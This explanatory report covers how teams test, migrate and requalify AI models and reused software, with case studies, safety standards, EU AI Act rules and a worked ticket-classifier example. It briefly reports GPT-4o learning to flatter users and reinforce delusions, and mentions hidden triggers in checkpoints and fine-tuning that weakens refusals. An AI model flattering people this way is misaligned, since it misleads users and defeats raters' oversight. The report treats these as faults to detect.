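The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault. If a model has learned to please the people who rate its answers, a trial that depends on whether people like its answers will favour it. Only the expert testers judged the answers in another way. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the numbers look good.

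Going back was fairly simple because the previous version could still handle every request, unlike the old software that Knight Capital restored.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison noted that people who relied on the old model for personal advice had lost it without warning, while developers could still use it through the API. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these users had said they preferred the older model and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming.

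Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compared the reaction to a mock funeral that admirers of another retired model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had held less than two weeks earlier. The response to GPT-5 suggested that AI companies should expect such attachment, even though the mourners had been easy to dismiss as eccentrics.

The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. At that point 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that its successor, by then GPT-5.2, felt colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. In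 the API, OpenAI is shutting down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o about a month later.

People disagreed about whether the change was a loss. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the danger. A negative flip requires an agreed right answer, but some users saw a less affectionate reply as a failure, while OpenAI intended it as an improvement. Advance notice matters whoever was right, because people can prepare for a change they dislike only if they know about it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice the second time, still far less than it promises developers.

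### Testing a replacement before switching

OpenAI advises developers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. The most representative requests come from the application's own users. Tursio took 110 questions from hundreds of real workloads and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. The moderate questions included reworded easy ones and queries that had failed before, while the hard ones depended on information the user hadn't stated. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this method has cut that to a couple of weeks.

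A suite of this size will still miss rare faults. If a new model fails on 1% of requests, 110 randomly chosen questions have about a one-in-three chance of revealing no failures. Tursio deliberately chose difficult questions, which should improve the odds of catching a fault, at least for the kinds of difficulty it has already seen.

Verint, which makes software for call centres, has published a more detailed comparison. Its question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 11 possible replacements in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. They first dropped two OpenAI models that could not reliably produce the XML format the product needed. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had a similar problem, but a few examples in the prompt fixed it.

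To judge the remaining answers, Verint used another language model. This automatic judge made mistakes, so three people graded a sample of answers to measure how many. On the company's own test questions, the judge approved about 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If a share *p* of a model's answers is correct, the judge should therefore approve:

`0.905 × p + 0.375 × (1 - p)`

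Solving this for *p* corrects the score. If the judge approves 80% of the old model's answers, about 80% are really correct. If it approves 85% of the new model's answers, about 90% are correct. The judge's errors make a real improvement of more than nine points look like five. Casey and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation that also allows for the small samples. The people graded only 55 answers from the company's test set, so the 37.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

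Verint chose the Qwen model for most of its service. Qwen's estimated accuracy on the company's questions was 9.8 points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Rewriting the prompt helped Verint less than it had helped Tursio. For an Amazon model that Verint also adopted, neither Amazon's automatic tool nor manual editing produced a prompt that was clearly better than the original. This may be because Verint's prompt already spelled out the format and rules, which Tursio's had left to the model.

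The method compares average accuracy but does not count negative flips, which is an important gap. A gain of 9.8 points could still include questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one does not. Verint had both models' answers to the same questions, so listing those cases would have taken little extra work.

Vendors also retire the tools used for testing. Verint used Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge, and Anthropic retired that model from its own API in June 2026, two months after the paper appeared. A new judge makes different mistakes, so people have to measure its accuracy again, although they can reuse the answers they have already graded. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its hosted evaluation tool.

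### Switching gradually

After testing, a team can roll out the new model in stages, starting with a small share of live requests. This limits the harm from an obvious failure, such as a format that the parser rejects, but it is much less effective at revealing negative flips. If the new model from the earlier example receives 500 requests, it fails on about 75, whereas the old model would have failed on 100. The team's monitoring shows an improvement, although the old model would have succeeded on 20 of the requests that the new one failed.

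To find the 20, the team has to run both models on the same requests and compare the answers. It can do this without showing users the second answer, but it pays for two models while the comparison lasts. As a cheaper addition, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a few "canary" cases that test characteristic behaviour, so that the team notices a change in the model's style early. A canary that presented a bad business plan and asked for an opinion might have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

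Another option is to keep both models and send only the riskiest requests to the old one. This requires a signal that identifies likely negative flips, because choosing requests at random would do more harm than good. In the example of 1,000 cases, sending back a random 10% would prevent about 4 of the 40 negative flips but lose about 9 of the 90 gains.

Sheng and Lu tested several signals on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was the new model's confidence in its own answer, and another compared the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the models helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. They describe three cases of sending 10% of requests back, and only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. That case used only 164 programming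 problems, and they chose the signal after seeing the results.

Using the signals also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not provide in full. The old model has to remain available too, so this arrangement can ease the transition to a new model but cannot remove the need for it.

### Training a model not to flip

Providers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

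`total error = error on all cases + λ × error on cases the old model got right`

With λ set to 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice. Raising λ preserves more of the old answers but makes it harder for the new model to improve elsewhere.

Later methods train the new model to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues did this with image classifiers, giving extra weight to certain examples. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) showed that negative flips also occur when developers update language models that classify text. It found that combining several models could reduce the flips even without using the old model, probably because averaging cancels some of each model's quirks, though running several models takes more computation.

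Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) applies the idea to larger language models by training a small adapter for the new model, meant to keep its improvements while staying compatible with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1%. The adapter worked best when the two models performed similarly, which is also when negative flips were most common. The rate exceeded 60% in some updates, partly because summaries were scored on a continuous scale, where even a small drop could count as a flip.

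*FlipGuard* (2024) extends this approach to training on human preferences, where the right answer is less clear. It constrains training to keep the model from getting worse at what it already did well.

These methods require access to the model's parameters, so they are of little direct use to a company that rents a model. A provider could use them, but it would have to decide whose cases to protect. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said that no provider can prevent regressions on every prompt, especially prompts that developers had tuned to an older model's quirks. This is reasonable, since OpenAI cannot train against test cases it has never seen, but it leaves most of the testing to the people who build the applications.

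### What pinning can and cannot do

When ChatGPT's users received the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, developers who had pinned a dated version in the API kept the same model. Pinning lets developers choose when to change models, and it makes faults easier to trace because they can rule out a new model version as the cause. Other parts of the service can still change. The server faults of August and September 2025 degraded Claude's answers without any new model version, and a provider can add or remove settings in a new version of its API.

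An application pinned to an old model version keeps that version's flaws, including any carried over in its parameters from an earlier checkpoint, and misses later improvements in accuracy and safety. In the example of 1,000 cases, staying with the old model avoids 40 new failures but keeps 90 that the new model would have fixed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each failure is. If the 40 are wrong medical doses and the 90 are clumsy summaries, the company should fix the 40 before switching.

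A pinned version can also cause an outage if nobody remembers its retirement date. Kim found this to be uncommon, identifying it as the immediate cause in 6 of the 118 genuine migrations on which both checkers agreed. But 94% of the changes in the study involved editing source code, because developers had written the model's name directly into the program. Putting the name in a single configuration setting would have made many of these one-line changes, though the new model would still have needed testing.

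The longer a team stays on one version, the more its prompts may depend on that version's behavior, and the larger the change when it finally upgrades. OpenAI now recommends that a developer who pinned GPT-4o in 2024 move straight to a GPT-6 model. Testing each new release, even without adopting it, would show which prompts are becoming a problem while the old model is still available for comparison. Tursio's first migration took about as long as the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises, so a team that starts building its tests when the notice arrives may not finish in time.

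## How engineering standards treat reused and inactive software

A team that replaces a model has to decide how much of its earlier testing is still valid. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have faced this decision with ordinary software for decades. Their standards set out when a maker can rely on earlier work and when it needs to requalify a component, which means testing the component again under the conditions of its new use.

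### An old approval on a new aircraft

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It assigns each program a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (none), and higher levels require more evidence. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes one acceptable way to reuse software approved under earlier editions.

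The aircraft maker first examines the software's record in other installations, including any open problem reports that could affect safety in the new one. It then compares the software's original level with the level the new installation requires. Software developed to Level 2 under the 1985 edition, for example, can be used at Level B, C or D but not at Level A. If the record and the level are acceptable and the software needs no changes, the original approval can carry over. If it needs changes, engineers use a change impact analysis to work out what the changes affect and which tests to repeat.

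This procedure is weakest for unchanged software. The FAA's flow chart has no step for checking whether the new aircraft will produce values outside the range the software was tested for, so a component like Ariane 5's inertial unit might pass with a clean record. DO-178C partly closes this gap by requiring engineers to verify the interfaces again when reused software connects to different software. Closing the rest of the gap depends on the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, and on someone comparing the aircraft's flight conditions with the software's limits.

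The FAA also has rules for software that mechanics load into equipment already on the aircraft. The equipment needs protection against a partial load, and staff must be able to verify the part number of the software they loaded. A similar check on each of Knight's eight servers would have found the one with the old code.

### Dead code and deactivated code

DO-178C divides inactive code into dead code and deactivated code. Dead code is there by mistake, serves no requirement and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft. Developers should remove it and then check what the removal affects. Deactivated code, such as an unused library function or a feature for another aircraft model, serves a requirement and is inactive by design.

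If deactivated code should never run on a given aircraft, the developers must show by analysis and testing that it cannot start accidentally. If it runs only in certain configurations, they must test it in those configurations. Applied to Cloudflare's firewall, the second requirement would have called for a test of an "execute" rule with the kill switch on.

Knight's Power Peg would have counted as deactivated code rather than dead code, because an order could start it. Knight would therefore have needed evidence that no order could start it, and reusing its flag would have invalidated that evidence.

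To find inactive code, engineers run tests derived from the requirements and record which parts of the program never ran. They must then explain each gap, which may come from a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code or deactivated code. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* notes that dead code may be left over from a programmer's change of approach, but that DO-178C allows no justification for keeping it.

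NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* groups the two kinds together and adds unused settings, results that the program calculates but never uses, and branches that are unreachable "under current configuration". Including such branches is a useful warning, because changing one setting may make them reachable. The aviation categories are more helpful for deciding what to do with the code, though, because an emergency routine and a forgotten experiment need different treatment.

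### Assumptions in cars, unknown origins in medical devices

ISO 26262 is the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed before anyone knows which car it will go into. The supplier must write down its assumptions about the car's requirements, and the carmaker must check each one.

Suppose a supplier of motor controllers assumes that the car will cut the power within 100 milliseconds of a fault signal. A carmaker whose system takes 200 milliseconds must speed it up, get the controller changed or show that the delay is safe. The Ariane inquiry recommended a similar approach to implicit assumptions. The approach works only for assumptions that the supplier recognises, and people easily overlook conditions that have held in every car so far.

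A carmaker can also argue that a component is "proven in use". BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists this argument separately from the qualification of software components, which relies on requirements and tests. ISO (2012) gives a worked example in its guide to the standard, which defines the candidate, analyses what has changed and compares the candidate's record with a target. The change analysis is essential because the record of one version in one kind of car may not apply to another version or another kind of car.

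IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, covers software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which means generally available software not developed for the device, or older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer that puts a public database library into an infusion pump must record the library's name, maker and version. If the pump's software could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer must also specify what it needs the library to do, what hardware and software the library needs, and whether any of the library's published bugs could create a hazard. The manufacturer also has to plan for updates and for the end of the maker's support.

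A public AI checkpoint used in a medical device would fit the definition of software of unknown provenance (SOUP) well, but the device's manufacturer would struggle to find a list of the checkpoint's known bugs. A database project records each fault and the versions it affects. Few checkpoints have a similar record, and a model's developers may not know about a behavior it acquired in training.

### How much a clean record proves

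Suppose a program fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it handles *n* inputs without a failure is `(1 - p)ⁿ`. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

`(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after a series of trials without a failure. The limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%, and after 30,000 it is 0.01%.

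Both limits assume that future inputs come from the same mix as the trials. Suppose the program reads invoices, and about 30 of the 30,000 in the trials, or 0.1%, were in a foreign currency. Since all 30 succeeded, the limit for foreign invoices alone is 3/30, or 10%. If the company moves the unchanged program to an office where 40% of invoices are foreign, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.4 × 10%, or 4%, which is 400 times the old limit.

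The record of 300 trials is even less useful, because there is a 74% chance that it contains no foreign invoices. If it contains none, the program could still fail on every foreign invoice, and these make up 40% of the new office's invoices.

To bring the limit for the new office back to 0.01%, the company would need about 12,000 successful foreign invoices. Collecting them in the old office would take 12 million trials at the old mix, while testing on the new office's own invoices would take 30,000.

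Ordinary software usually gives the same result when it receives the same input in the same state, so processing the same invoice 30,000 times is much closer to one trial than to 30,000.

ISO 26262 applies the same reasoning to operating hours. For its strictest safety level, D, the target is fewer than one incident per billion hours, and demonstrating that rate takes 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident. The factor is 1.2 instead of 3 because the standard accepts 70% confidence here. A million cars, each running 400 hours a year, would take three years to accumulate those hours. Many software components could never reach that total, and the record of one that did would cover only the kind of driving those cars had done. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* finds similar arguments in several safety standards under names such as "prior use" and "field experience", and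 warns against relying on them alone.

### When reuse reduces defects

Despite these cautions, studies of ordinary software projects generally suggest that reusing a component is safer than rewriting it. *Effects of Reuse on Quality, Productivity, and Economics* (Lim, 1994) reports about 0.9 defects per thousand lines in reused code at one Hewlett-Packard group, compared with 4.1 in new code.

In *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability*, Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues (2004) also found that reused components in a large Ericsson telecoms system had fewer defects for their size than the others, and that developers changed them less between releases. A larger share of their defects were in the most severe category, but fewer appeared after delivery. The researchers took this as a sign that developers gave those defects priority.

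*Enabling Reuse-Based Software Development of Large-Scale Systems* (Selby, 2005) examines 2,954 modules in 25 NASA systems. Modules that developers reused unchanged had the fewest faults per line. Modules in which they had revised at least a quarter of the code took the most effort to correct, even more than new modules. Extensively revising old code can therefore be a worse choice than reusing it unchanged or writing new code.

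None of this proves that reuse itself prevents defects. Developers choose what to reuse, and they presumably prefer components that already work well. In Selby's study, the modules reused without revision were small and made few calls to other modules, which would probably have made them reliable anyway. Users have also had more time to find the faults in an older component.

Defect counts also leave out much of what went wrong in this report's spacecraft cases. Ariane 5's inertial unit shut down as its specification required, so an engineer comparing the code with that specification might have recorded no defect. Leveson could be right, then, that reuse creates particular safety risks even if reused code has fewer ordinary bugs.

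The evidence is still a strong argument against rewriting as a general policy. New code would bring new defects, and its developers could make the same wrong assumption about the new setting. It is usually better to keep a sound component and spend some of the savings on requalifying it. Rewriting makes more sense when a component would need major revision, or when nobody can establish what assumptions it relies on.

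### Legal duties for modified AI models

The EU's AI Act has rules for people who modify or repurpose someone else's AI. Its strictest requirements cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The company that puts a system on the market under its own name, called the provider, must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

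| What someone does | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of its original training computation | Becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Becomes its provider and needs a new conformity assessment | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
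| Gives another AI system a high-risk purpose | Becomes the provider of a high-risk system | The same two dates |

Changing an AI system's purpose can make it high-risk under the EU AI Act, even without any technical change. A classifier for support tickets is not normally high-risk, but if a city used it to rank emergency calls, it would have a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidelines under which the provider's documents and advertising largely determine a system's purpose. A system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. This gives companies a legal reason to state a component's operating envelope.

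The European Commission's amended *Article 25* requires the original provider to help whoever takes over its role. This includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A provider that fails to help can be fined. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under the EU AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a vendor that replaces the model beneath a recruitment tool. Whether the replacement is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it, so a provider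 can reduce later work by describing its plans broadly at the start.

Schnurr describes a harder case in a hospital, where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan that the original assessment covered. Some patients may now fall into a lower risk class and get less sensitive alarms, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, but the interface contract between them has changed. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on such combinations.

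For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the one-third threshold was set high so that most fine-tuning stays below it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that a modifier who cannot find out how much computation the original model took can use fixed thresholds instead. These are a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

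The computation used in fine-tuning is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Cao's group badly weakened some models' refusals by fine-tuning them on 1,600 harmless examples, which might amount to a 20-millionth of the original training text. The fine-tuning data would have to be nearly seven million times larger to reach a third of that text.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that the Act and its guidelines do not settle who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Contracts could assign that responsibility, but Orrick warns that an open model may lose its exemptions if the terms are restrictive, because the exemptions require a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does accept narrow restrictions for safety.

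AI companies also have much less detailed guidance than aircraft makers. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one European standard supporting the high-risk rules has been published. It covers the provider's quality management, and the others are still in development.

### Model cards and bills of materials

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed model cards, which should state what a model is for, how its makers tested it, how well it works for different groups and where people should not use it. A model card is the closest thing a checkpoint has to a written operating envelope.

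An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, such as the original checkpoint, datasets, software libraries and licences. Two established formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and data. If somebody finds a hidden trigger in a public checkpoint, a company with these lists can search them for every product that uses the checkpoint. A model card is more useful for judging whether a checkpoint suits a new product.

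Many model cards leave out the information most needed for this judgement. Liang and colleagues studied cards from Hugging Face in *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024). Developers filled in the training section most often, but fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything under limitations, and the evaluation section was similarly sparse. About a third of the models that Laufer's group mapped had no card.

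There is less evidence about how complete AI bills of materials are. A tool that builds one from a model's card and public listing cannot identify a dataset or parent model that the developer never declared. Even a complete list would not show what the model learned from each item.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date information about a model's capabilities, limitations and training data to companies that build on it. But it exempts providers of free and open-source models from this duty, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption therefore covers many public checkpoints that developers fine-tune.

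### Requalifying a ticket classifier

Suppose a company that makes home internet routers has fine-tuned a public checkpoint to sort customer support tickets into four queues: billing, delivery, fault and safety. About one ticket in 1,000 concerns safety, usually because a power supply has overheated. The classifier has worked well for two years, and the company now wants to use it for a new electric bicycle, which brings in 1,000 tickets a day. About 20 of those concern safety, including brake failures and battery fires.

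The team starts by listing the classifier's limits. The classifier was trained on English tickets about routers and reads only the first 512 tokens of each ticket. The bicycle customers write 15% of their tickets in German, so the team decides to send those to people. Some customers also send long e-mails, and a mention of smoke in the last paragraph might never reach the model, so the team decides to split long tickets into parts. This list can miss any limit that nobody has noticed. For example, the engineers may not realise that the model links "charger" with delivery because router customers usually mentioned chargers when one was missing from the box.

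Next, the team inventories the inactive parts of the code, the settings and the model's list of categories. It finds a set of keyword rules that take over if the model does not respond within two seconds. The rules contain only router terms, so the team rewrites them and tests them by switching the model off. It also finds a fifth category, "2023 recall", which the company retired but never removed from the model. The router software sent tickets in this category to the fault queue, but the bicycle software would discard them, so the team blocks the category. No inventory can list the learned behaviours stored in the model's parameters, including any that came with the original checkpoint.

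The interface checks cover the data that the classifier exchanges with the bicycle division's software. The classifier returns a category number and a confidence between 0 and 1. The new software numbers its queues differently and takes confidence as a percentage, so it would read 0.9 as less than 1% and treat every answer as very uncertain. Both values are valid numbers, so neither program would report an error. The team checks for such mismatches by sending known tickets of every category through the whole system and confirming which queue each one reaches. This test can miss a mismatch that affects only unusual tickets, or one introduced after the test.

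Tests on new traffic are the most informative step. Staff label 2,000 recent bicycle tickets without seeing the classifier's answers. About 40 of these tickets concern safety, so a classifier that never chose the safety queue could still be right 98% of the time, which makes overall accuracy a poor measure. If the classifier finds all 40, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% for the share of safety tickets it misses, or as many as three every two days.

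Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 safety tickets, which means labelling about 15,000 tickets in all. Searching old tickets for "fire" and "smoke" would be quicker, but it would mostly find the easy ones and miss tickets such as one saying that the bicycle smells odd while charging. Tickets collected in winter may also differ from those collected in a heatwave. If another program already sorts the bicycle tickets, the team should also list the negative flips, especially any safety reports that only the old program catches.

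For the deployment check, each server calculates a fingerprint of its model file, vocabulary, category list and settings, and accepts tickets only if the fingerprint matches the approved one. The team also sends the same 50 test tickets to every server. It takes the list of servers from live traffic records because the installation tool's list might omit a machine. Matching fingerprints show that every server has the same files, but not that the team approved the right ones.

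Finally, before launch, the team agrees on a stop rule and on who may apply it without first finding the cause. Once someone applies it, every ticket goes to a person. Going back to the router version would not help, since it was never tested on bicycles. One possible trigger is a day with eight or fewer tickets in the safety queue, which normally receives 20. Chance alone would cause this about once in 500 days. The trigger would quickly detect a classifier that had stopped recognising safety reports altogether. But if the classifier missed a fifth of them, the queue would still receive about 16 a day, and the alarm would take about 45 days on average to go off.

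The team therefore adds a second trigger. Every day, staff read 200 random tickets from the other three queues and stop the classifier if any ticket concerns safety. If the classifier is missing four safety tickets a day, this check has about a 60% chance of finding one on the first day and a 94% chance within three days. Some customers with dangerous bicycles would still have waited in the wrong queue by then. To avoid that at the start, staff could read every ticket for the first 15 days while the classifier runs without affecting anything. This would also supply the 300 safety tickets that the earlier test lacked.
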